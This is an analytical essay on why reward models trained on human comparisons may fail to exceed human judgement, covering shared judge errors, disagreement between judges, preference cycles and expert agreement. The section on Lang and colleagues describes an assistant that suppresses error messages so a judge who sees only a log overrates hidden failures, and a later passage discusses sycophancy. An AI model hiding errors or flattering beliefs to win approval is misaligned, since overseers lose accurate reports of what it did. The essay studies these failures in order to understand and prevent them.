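The fine-tuned models learned by imitating published books, not by maximising a reward model's score. They were also compared with MFA-trained writers rather than with the authors whose books they imitated. A system can beat one group of writers by imitating a better one, so these results don't show that the models surpassed the best writing in their training data.

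Research on reward models for fiction supports a more modest conclusion. *StoryAlign* (2026) finds that existing reward models capture people's preferences between stories poorly, and often favour AI-written stories over human ones. A new reward model, trained on human preferences, generally picked better stories in best-of-n sampling, but this was an improvement over other ways of choosing among AI outputs, not over human writing. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) checks its reward model against 500 pairs of stories judged by screenwriters, and is designed to compare the resulting stories with those of baseline systems. The summaries that judges preferred to Reddit users' own are better evidence that reward modelling can help AI beat human writing.

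Experts and lay readers judge the writing of prompted models so differently that a goal of "readers prefer it" needs to specify which readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes the same conflict across earlier studies, in which lay readers often preferred AI texts, in one case even to Shakespeare, while expert judges consistently favoured human ones. It identifies a group of mostly lay readers who care more about accessible, linguistically rich prose. A publisher of popular fiction might reasonably train a model on those readers' reactions. If the publisher wants a book that critics will admire, those reactions are only weak evidence of whether they will.

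### When a reaction stands in for something else

One can test whether a reaction is the goal by asking whether the designers would be satisfied with the reaction alone. A fundraiser who wants a donation today has succeeded once the money arrives. A teacher whose students say they learned a lot has not necessarily succeeded, because the students' reaction is only evidence of learning, and what they learned may be false.

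The participants in the debater experiments were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated as strongly as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the systems. A reward model trained on participants' impressions could predict them perfectly and still be a bad guide to whether people were well informed, and it could even favour a policy that misleads people.

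How much people agree can also be a poor predictor of whether they act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI conversations increased support for real petitions and whether people signed them. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed attitudes the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

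With so few conditions, these correlations are very uncertain. The true value of the first could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing their attitudes, but the least effective for getting them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. A campaign that wanted signatures but trained its reward model on attitudes might therefore choose the wrong replies, even if every participant reported their attitude correctly.

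The results also depend on when reactions are measured. Five to ten months after the attitude experiments with human persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants about the same policies again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI still led by 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

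An advertiser who needs a sale that afternoon may not care about this decline, but someone trying to change minds before an election months away should care a great deal. Immediate reactions are easy to measure accurately, but that person can use them only to predict later attitudes. They would do better to train on attitudes measured months later, although those take longer to collect and many participants never answer the second survey.

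## Errors that judges share

Collecting more judgements cancels random mistakes but not shared ones, which is why averaging across Goldberg's 29 clinicians barely improved their weights. Reward models are good at learning shared mistakes because these form regular patterns in the data.

### How voting makes a shared error worse

Suppose judges compare pairs of answers to technical questions. On four-fifths of the pairs, nothing misleads them, and each judge picks the better answer 80% of the time. On the other fifth, the worse answer is longer and sounds more certain, and each judge picks the better answer only 30% of the time. Overall, each judge is right on 70% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3).

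If the judges otherwise err independently, a majority vote has these results:

| Judges voting | Right on ordinary pairs | Right on misleading pairs | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 76% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | 79% |
| 9 | 98% | 10% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The overall figure rises at first because most pairs are ordinary. On the misleading pairs, each extra judge makes the vote more likely to be wrong, until it is always wrong.

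If a reward model can recognise from their text the pairs that mislead judges, more data makes its estimates more precise but leaves the ranking wrong. When judges choose the better answer in 30% of comparisons of such pairs, the Bradley-Terry model fits best if the better answer scores 0.85 lower than the worse one. The standard error of that gap is about 0.22 with 100 comparisons and about 0.02 with 10,000.

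The rate at which judges agree does not reveal the errors they share. In this example two judges agree on 66% of pairs, because they agree on 68% of the ordinary ones and 58% of the misleading ones. A developer who assumed that all errors were independent and all pairs equally hard would calculate from this that each judge was right 78% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. The judges of news summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment agreed at almost the same rate, so their accuracy could also have been well below an estimate based on those assumptions.

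Testing the model on new comparisons is even more misleading. A reward model that always predicts the majority's choice matches an individual judge on 78% of pairs, while a perfect one matches on only 70%. When judges make only random errors, no model can match their choices more often than a perfect one. But when they share errors, a developer who keeps the reward model that best predicts their choices will discard the perfect one.

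### Why a perfect copy of a person is not enough

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments on robots and games, makes a general version of this argument in an essay about inferring people's goals from their behaviour. He imagines a computer with unlimited processing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The computer only has to work out roughly what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the practical obstacles, but he thinks it is still wide open.

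A perfectly accurate model of a person also predicts the person's mistakes, so it leads to "human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, a system must identify those mistakes and discard them, which is why Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair".

In RLHF, shared errors limit how well the reward model can judge more than how well the policy can write. A reward model that copied a judge perfectly could still train a policy to write better than the judge, but it would reject every good output that the judge would reject.

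Fitting a reward model can still remove random error, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that judges usually pick the better output and that the rest of their choices are chance. By ignoring the chance part, a reward model can outperform the judges it learned from. This assumption works well on the ordinary pairs in the example above, but on the misleading pairs it leads the model to treat the 30% of choices that were right as random errors.

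A better theory of mistakes is hard to develop. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from rationality is any easier than describing all of their behaviour. The usual machine learning method, training a model to predict behaviour more accurately, can't produce the theory either, because better predictions don't show which parts of the behaviour were mistakes.

### Behaviour does not separate values from mistakes

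Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a formal version of this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

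The proof is trivial, since the planner can simply ignore the reward and output the observed behaviour. But the consequences are awkward. Take a judge who usually picks the more accurate answer but falls for confident ones. All of these explanations predict exactly the same choices:

| What the judge wants | How the judge chooses |
|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Sensibly, except that confident wording misleads them |
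| Exactly the mix of accuracy and confidence that they pick | Without any mistakes |
| Inaccurate answers | By aiming for the opposite of what they want, and confident wording misleads them |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit |

Scientists usually resolve such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Explanations like the second and fourth are then among the simplest possible, because a program can build them from the behaviour with hardly any extra code. The third is about as simple as the first, because it only puts a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner. So scientists can't even tell whether the judge likes accuracy or hates it by preferring the simplest explanation.

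They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and mistakes would have to include how strong such effects are in every situation. Cultures also differ in how they explain the same behaviour, and people change their minds about which of their choices were rational.

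This last part of the argument is qualitative and ends in a conjecture. The formal results also depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, because program lengths vary between languages. And we have little reason to think a neural network learns the explanation with the shortest program.

The result still shows that developers need some assumption about human error that doesn't come from observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". They point out that people constantly judge one another irrational and often agree, which would be impossible unless they shared such assumptions. One such assumption, built into the Bradley-Terry model, is that the output judges pick more often is the better one. This excludes the perverse judge in the third row, but it is false on exactly the pairs where most judges make the same mistake.

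### Assuming more about the judge

Treating human errors as noise may be good enough in narrow tasks. Christiano accepts that people act roughly rationally in some domains, and that this assumption could work for driving from one place to another, but he doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. Most of the tasks that led developers to RLHF lie in between. Judging whether a simulated robot has done a backflip is close to the driving case, while judging a legal argument probably isn't.

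Developers can also identify a particular bias and correct for it. If they believe that judges overrate confident wording, they could fit a model in which each choice depends on accuracy and confidence, then score new outputs on accuracy alone. The comparisons can show that confidence affects the choices, if the pairs vary enough, but the developers have to decide whether it should. They could be wrong to exclude it, because confident wording is sometimes justified. Armstrong and Mindermann mention earlier work that infers people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead.

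Using trusted labels also requires an assumption about whose judgement is correct. When developers let a pharmacist overrule a layperson about a dose, they treat any disagreement between the two as the layperson's mistake.

### Modelling what the judge sees and believes

Some errors come from missing information, and these may be easier to model than errors of reasoning. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who see only part of what an AI system did. In its main example, an assistant is asked to install two programs and the judge reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the assistant either never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

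Suppose that skipping the second program is worth 0, a hidden failure is worth −4, and the judge thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure. The judge will then value the silent log at −1. Standard RLHF treats this as the value of what actually happened, so it scores both events at −1, which is 3 points too high for the hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues instead treat the verdict as an average over what the judge thinks might have happened. If developers know the judge's beliefs, the same feedback says only that

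0.75 × value of skipping + 0.25 × value of a hidden failure = −1

Other comparisons give other equations, and with enough equations, developers can sometimes work out each value separately, even though the judge never saw the two events apart.

Reward models sometimes can't exceed human judgement because different behaviours can look the same to the judge. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. If the judge thinks the two cases equally likely, only the average of their values can be inferred from the feedback. An average of 5 could come from values of 6 without suppression and 4 with it, or from 0 without it and 10 with it. Even unlimited feedback wouldn't settle which pair is right. If the reward model inferred the second pair, a policy trained on it would learn to suppress errors.

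Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of two toy problems, using a simulated judge. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four. A version that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the feedback was ambiguous and the assistant kept hiding errors. The feedback was also ambiguous in one of the three successes, which they attribute to luck. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

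With human judges, researchers would have to find out what each one believes. Those beliefs vary, and nobody reading a long log forms an opinion about every possible state of the computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what judges expect about the features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the same idea in theory by interpreting feedback as a response to what the judge believed the AI had done.

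The approach could help with the wrong doses in earlier examples. Suppose laypeople prefer a well-written answer because they assume its dose is right, and their other choices show that they reject wrong doses when they notice them. A reward model that accounted for both the correct dose and this assumption could give the answer a lower score, which would reflect laypeople's values better than their own choice did. But this requires a pretrained model that has learned the correct dose. Developers must also be right that laypeople assumed the dose was correct, since some may have noticed the error and not cared.

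### Close pairs and hidden differences

Judges often miss relevant information that is in front of them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examines what can be learned from comparisons when judges have limited attention. Judges might split almost evenly on each of two pairs of answers for different reasons. The answers in one pair could be about equally good, while in the other pair one answer could contain a serious flaw that takes effort to find. Xing describes the first pair as hard because the answers are close in quality, and the second as hard because the difference is hidden. The Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs the same small gap in score.

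Xing's formula separates the two cases:

ℓ = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in quality that a judge would see after careful thought. The attention multiplier β, which can't be negative, measures how much that difference affects the choice. The default η covers influences unrelated to quality, such as the order or format of the answers. The result, ℓ, is the log-odds of the choice, which the Bradley-Terry model would treat as the difference between two scores.

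| Pair | Δ | β | η | ℓ | Judges who pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Hidden | 4 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Misleading | 4 | 0.1 | −1.25 | −0.85 | 30% |

The numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Low attention alone can reduce the judges to guessing, but most of them will be wrong only if they also have a default that favours the worse answer, as in the last row.

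The formula draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people spend mental effort only where it seems worthwhile. Xing says that the formula is motivated by the theory but not fully derived from it, so the results that follow hold only as far as the formula describes real judges.

If judges pay the same attention to every pair and have no default, the scores shrink or stretch but their order stays correct. A consistent default does more harm. If judges give every answer in a familiar format the same bonus, the Bradley-Terry model can fit their choices perfectly, so the bonus becomes part of the score and nothing in the data looks odd.

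#### How correct majorities can give a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when there is no default and the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, three answers A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. Judges prefer A to B and A to C only narrowly, but they easily see that B is better than C. The log-odds of these choices are ε, ε and 5ε, where ε sets how strong the preferences are overall. With ε = 0.4 and equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted model looks like this:

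| Pair | Judges who pick the better answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first.

This happens because gaps between scores have to add up. The judges' choices imply that A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2, so A should lead C by 2.4. But the choices between A and C imply a lead of only 0.4. No set of scores can match all three gaps, and the best compromise spreads the discrepancy over the three pairs, which puts A's score below B's. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of this compromise more precise.

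A more flexible model wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Xing proves that, for any proposed set of true qualities, some choice of defaults makes the formula match the judges' choices exactly. This is much the same difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann found, because the defaults can account for any behaviour that the proposed values don't explain.

#### How many labels a hidden difference needs

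Even when attention is known and there is no default, hidden differences are expensive to learn. Suppose one answer is better than the other by δ, and the only question is which. To get this right with at least 90% reliability, whichever answer is better, any method needs at least about

2.56 / (β²δ²)

comparisons when βδ is small. The constant changes with the reliability required, but the number always grows in proportion to 1/(β²δ²). For a difference of 1, an attention multiplier of 0.1 means at least 256 comparisons, and a multiplier of 0.01 means about 25,600. At zero attention, no number is enough.

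A tenfold increase in attention is worth as much as a hundredfold increase in labels. Asking a few judges to spend an hour checking each answer could therefore be more effective than asking hundreds to glance at it, provided the extra time lets them notice flaws they would otherwise miss.

Developers who look for the most informative pairs to label can end up choosing uninformative ones. In the standard model, a pair that splits judges evenly carries the most information about the gap in quality between the two responses. But if judges split evenly because they can't see the difference, their choices are essentially random and carry almost no information about that gap.

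#### A test on public votes

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The dataset had 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group of models, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

If every model had a single score, the log-odds would add up to zero around any loop, such as from A to B, B to C and C back to A. Chance alone makes the sum differ slightly from zero. Xing measured the share of variation in the log-odds that no set of scores could explain. That share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated votes that followed a single set of scores. Only about 0.8% of the simulations produced a share that large.

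The votes therefore probably don't follow a single set of scores, but they come close. After a rough correction for noise, using one score per model loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, whereas a vote can carry up to 1 bit. The evidence against a single set of scores also weakens if ties count as half a win for each side, because the p-value rises from 0.008 to 0.06.

Uneven attention isn't the only possible cause of loops that don't add up. Many different people compared each pair of models on many different prompts, and mixing different preferences can also produce such loops. Even if every loop had added up, the judges could still have been wrong, because a default that they all share doesn't stop the loops from adding up. If all voters gave longer answers the same bonus, a single set of scores would fit perfectly and still be wrong about quality.

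### Which features sway judges

Length, fluency, format and confident wording are likely sources of shared error, because judges can check them at a glance. Xing cites earlier research in which reward models picked up surface regularities such as response length. The reward model for summaries also favoured longer ones, more strongly than the judges did.

To measure such a bias in judges, researchers need a task in which they control quality separately. Xing uses an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The researchers knew the right answer and tracked where people looked. At the same difference in quality, looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-step improvement in its angle. Between two equally good bars, that would mean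 choosing it 71% of the time instead of 50%. People may also look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of looking on the choice.

The effect of quality on choices varied sixfold between participants. People took 2.2 seconds on average to choose when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so decision times gave information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none. For this reason, Xing suggests that companies collecting feedback should record decision times.

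Response times might help less with hidden flaws than with tilted bars. A bar's tilt is visible, so a slow choice means the two bars are similar. A judge who never suspects a flaw in a fluent answer may choose it quickly, and the developer would then take the speed as a sign of a large, real difference between the answers.

If judges also prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, a reward model will learn to score those answers higher, which leads to the behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. This bias is harder to remove than a preference for length, because answers that confirm a judge's belief are often correct. Judges with opposing beliefs favour different answers, so the bias is a shared error only on questions where most judges hold the same false belief.

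### Is there an error floor that data cannot lower?

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) connects sycophancy and similar failures to a limit on how much information people can pass on through feedback. In its model, what a person truly wants becomes an internal judgement, which then becomes the feedback that the system receives. Each stage can carry only a limited amount of information, and the stage that carries less sets the overall limit, which the paper calls the capacity.

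Suppose there are M equally likely things the person might want, and the system's answer is right for one and wrong for the others. Measuring information in bits, Cao's bound becomes

chance of error ≥ 1 − (capacity + 1) / log₂(M)

With 1,024 possibilities, log₂(M) is 10. A single choice between two outputs carries at most 1 bit, so the system must be wrong at least 80% of the time. If the feedback carried 4 bits, the minimum error rate would be 50%, or 75% with about a million possibilities. The formula doesn't include the size of the training set, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot bring the error rate below the minimum.

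That conclusion depends heavily on the model's setup. Each piece of feedback concerns a newly drawn goal, and the system must respond using only that message and some public context. A million earlier examples can teach it how to interpret messages, but they add no information about the current goal. By contrast, when a developer collects thousands of comparisons about what makes a good summary, they all concern roughly the same goal. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one goal from 1,024 if the answers are reliable, and noisy answers only increase the number needed.

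The proof also assumes that the context gives no clue about which goal the person has. But a pretrained model usually starts with a good idea of what people want from a summary, which leaves far fewer plausible goals than the formula counts. Nobody has measured the capacity of a human judge for tasks like this, so the bound doesn't yet give a number for any real system.

Pooling many comparisons about one goal fails only if they all leave out the same thing. If judges can't tell accurate medical answers from ones that merely sound accurate, a reward model can't learn which kind people want from even a million of their comparisons, and this shared blind spot sets a lower limit on the model's error.

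## Disagreement between judges

Two judges who compare the same pair of answers may choose differently because one was careless, because one knew something the other didn't, or because they want different things. Suppose a student asks an AI system how to pay for college, and one answer explains loans while the other explains grants for low-income families. A judge might skim both and click the wrong button. Another might prefer the loan answer without knowing that it quotes an out-of-date interest rate. Two careful judges who know the same facts may still disagree because only one comes from a family that would qualify for a grant.

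The careless judge would correct their mistake if they looked again, and the uninformed judge would if they learned more. Fitting a model can cancel out careless mistakes when they are independent, and developers can give better-informed judges more weight. But neither of the two careful judges is wrong. A reward model that agrees with one of them hasn't outperformed the other's judgement, and "better than human" has no meaning for this pair of answers until someone specifies which judge's standard to use.

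Judges may disagree because some were careless, some lacked relevant facts, or they hold different values, and the recorded choices look the same in all three cases. To tell these causes apart, developers could show judges the same pair of responses again a few weeks later, which would expose carelessness, and then give everyone the facts that some of them lacked. Any remaining disagreement probably reflects values.

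### One score for people who want different things

Suppose 60% of judges mildly prefer answer A, each valuing it 1 point more than answer B, while 40% strongly prefer B, each valuing it 5 points more than A. Averaged over all the judges, B is worth 1.4 points more than A (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1).

Suppose 60% of judges mildly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B. If every judge picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model fits best when A scores 0.41 higher than B. A policy trained to maximise this score would give everyone A. The fitted scores would be the same if the minority's preference were mild and the majority's strong, or if everyone preferred A and 40% of the choices were mistakes. Giving everyone A would correct the judges' errors if those choices were mistakes, but in this example it ignores what 40% of the judges want.

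Carelessness can help the minority. If each judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, members of the majority pick A only 73% of the time because they don't care much, while members of the minority pick B 99% of the time. A then wins 44% of comparisons, so B gets the higher score. But developers can't count on judges being more careless when they care less about the choice.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms the students who need the money. The paper also warns that the opposite policy, serving whoever has the most extreme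 preferences, could be dangerous. Adding up points also assumes that one person's 5 points can be compared with another's 1, which no set of A-or-B choices can establish.

### Why the other options matter

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's income or the instructions the judge received. They prove that, with hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks outputs by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An output's Borda count is the share of judges who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

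With only two answers, this is a majority vote. In an example with a third answer, C, the majority ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A, so everyone considers C worse than B.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

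B now ranks first, although 60% of judges would choose A over either alternative and nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Adding C let the minority show that they like A least. If the majority had instead ranked C between A and B, and the minority had ranked it below both, A's lead would have grown. The ranking therefore depends partly on which other outputs the policy happened to write.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an output's Borda count can also be read as the share of all outputs that a judge considers worse, averaged over judges. Because this measures how each judge ranks the output, not how strongly they feel about it, it usually gives extreme preferences less weight than an average of benefits would. The Borda count and the average benefit rank outputs the same way when hidden context spreads opinions in the same way for every output. In general, however, no method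 can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

A real reward model may depart from the Borda ranking. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each output any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also reports an objection to treating RLHF as an election. Elections have a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas a policy can write an enormous range of related outputs, and the policy changes as feedback comes in.

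Borda counts can also reward dishonesty. If the majority in the example falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the counts would become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win. Contractors who see one random pair at a time have little reason to do this, but users with a stake in a product's behaviour might have more.

### A cycle that no score can represent

Now suppose three judges rank three answers like this:

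| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three scores can match these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The Bradley-Terry model fits best when all three scores are equal, so it predicts an even split on every pair. Limited attention can also produce cycles, but these judges noticed everything and each is consistent.

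In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle, such as a majority preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If three judges rank three answers at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle. But as the number of answers grows, the chance of at least one cycle quickly approaches 100%, even when some answers tend to rank higher than others.

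A cycle among poor answers does little harm, because the policy should avoid all of them anyway. Cycles matter more when no answer beats all the others. Liu and colleagues show that the lack of such a winner also becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, though more slowly. With three judges, having a hundred times as many answers cuts the chance of a winner to roughly a tenth of what it was.

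These results assume that chance plays a large part in the judges' rankings. Real judges mostly agree that a clear answer beats gibberish, which rules out many cycles. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed, giving each model a single score lost very little information. But that test compared models across many prompts, so it could have missed cycles among answers to a single contested question.

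### Keeping the disagreement in the model

A reward model can predict a distribution of scores for each output instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a version that predicts a mean and a spread, where a wide spread is a sign that hidden context matters. They tested it on comparisons collected by Anthropic. Half were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and the model's input did not show which were which. They also used prompts written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

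| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, trained on both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same distribution, using its pessimistic end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution made the model safer only when each answer was scored near the bottom of its distribution, so that it had to do well by both standards. That works when the objection is that an answer is dangerous, but it would also let a small group that dislikes a political or religious view push that view out of the policy's answers. A wide spread also doesn't show who disagrees, or whether they differ in values or were careless.

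Training a separate reward model for each group of judges would show how the groups' preferences differ. Developers would need to know which group each judge belongs to, or which standard the judge applied, and datasets often don't record either. Each model would also learn from less data. Under the error bound from Zhu and colleagues, a model trained on a tenth of the comparisons has about three times the error. Someone must still decide which model to use for a given user, and members of a group may disagree with each other.

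A general preference model takes two outputs and predicts what share of people would prefer each. Because it doesn't give each output a score, it can represent a cycle. In Nash learning, a method introduced by Google DeepMind researchers, developers use such a model to look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three judges above, that policy produces each of A, B and C a third of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a response to the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that preferences never form cycles.

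A general preference model needs more evaluations than a model that gives scores, because scoring 16 outputs takes 16 evaluations and comparing every pair takes 120. It also doesn't measure how strongly judges feel. In the example with a 60% majority, A beats both alternatives, so Nash learning gives everyone A every time. Liu and colleagues show that the trained policy varies its answers only when no answer beats all the others. In that case, a user who asks the same contested question twice may get different advice.

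### How often experts agree

Hiring experts should reduce disagreement that comes from ignorance, but it may not resolve differences in values. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then worked separately without knowing which of four models had produced each response. They rated eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness, from 1 to 5.

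Jafari and colleagues measured reliability as the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between responses. For a single psychiatrist, it was 0.27 overall and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall figure to 0.53. Disagreement was greatest for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts and smallest for ADHD, but the difference was only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

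Reliability was lowest for "boundaries", which covers how clearly a response states the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist said a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In judging responses overall, one psychiatrist looked first for possible harm, another asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third put most weight on cultural context.

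The interviews are good evidence that values, or at least ideas about good care, explain part of the disagreement. How much they explain is unclear, because no psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so carelessness could not be measured. The reliability figures also include disagreement that arises only because one judge is harsher throughout. Asking the psychiatrists to compare responses would remove most of that, because a judge who gives nearly everything a 2 expresses almost no preference between responses. A reward model trained on their choices might therefore have received less contradictory feedback than the ratings suggest.

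Agreement among professionals in other fields depends heavily on the question they answer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had people from 44 occupations compare pieces of work typical of their jobs, such as reports and spreadsheets, without telling them whether a person or an AI system had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) asked evaluators to judge AI systems' work on remote projects as a reasonable client would. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) gave experts a list of specific requirements and asked whether each piece of work met them.

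| Question | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the AI's work better than the person's, worse or equal? | Patwardhan and colleagues | 70.8%, counting a tie against a win as half |
| Which of two AI systems' work is better, or are they equal? | *Remote Labor Index* | 56.9% |
| Did the AI system complete the project acceptably? | *Remote Labor Index* | 94.4% |
| Does the work meet this requirement? | Singh and colleagues | 99.8% |

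The 70.8% agreement is only about 15 points above chance, since two people choosing at random among the three verdicts would agree 56% of the time under that scoring. Agreement was highest for the weakest AI models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so we expect it to fall as models improve, even if the judges stay equally good. In *Remote Labor Index*, by contrast, evaluators gave opposite verdicts in only 5.9% of comparisons, so most of the disagreement was over whether there was a difference worth noting.

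Singh and colleagues attribute their near-perfect agreement to objective requirements, such as a correct value or a required field. Psychiatrists would probably agree almost as often on whether a response says "I am an AI", but they can still disagree about whether the checklist should count that sentence. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators wrote their own marking criteria for each question, averaging 10.7 items, and two annotators' lists differed by 3.6 items on average. Experts can be fairly consistent when they apply criteria that someone else has settled. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts applied written editorial standards they hadn't helped to write. Their agreement was 0.83 for classifying types of source and 0.69 on a second standard, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

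### When low agreement is a limit

If judges disagree because of random mistakes, low agreement mainly makes a good reward model hard to recognise. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four school-counselling experts rated 24 sessions for overall helpfulness. The reliability was 0.53 for one expert and 0.82 for the average of all four. That average correlated at only 0.57 with a separate set of single ratings of the same sessions. Dividing 0.57 by √(0.53 × 0.82) corrects for the noise in both sets and gives about 0.86, so the two sets seem to measure nearly the same thing.

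This correction treats all disagreement as noise, which would be misleading for the psychiatrists. By the same statistical theory, averaging the judgements of about 11 psychiatrists with a similar mix of views would raise overall reliability from 0.27 to 0.80. But this stable average would be a compromise between different ideas of good care, and perhaps none of the 11 would endorse it.

Disagreement also limits how well any model can predict an individual's answer. If 60% of people would label a comment as joyful and 40% as surprised, a model that must name one emotion will disagree with a randomly chosen person at least 40% of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates how much of an emotion classifier's error is unavoidable because judges disagree. On GoEmotions, a public dataset of labelled text, the classifier's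 label differed from a random judge's 38.8% of the time when the emotions were grouped into seven categories. The most cautious estimate is that at least about 33% of this error was unavoidable.

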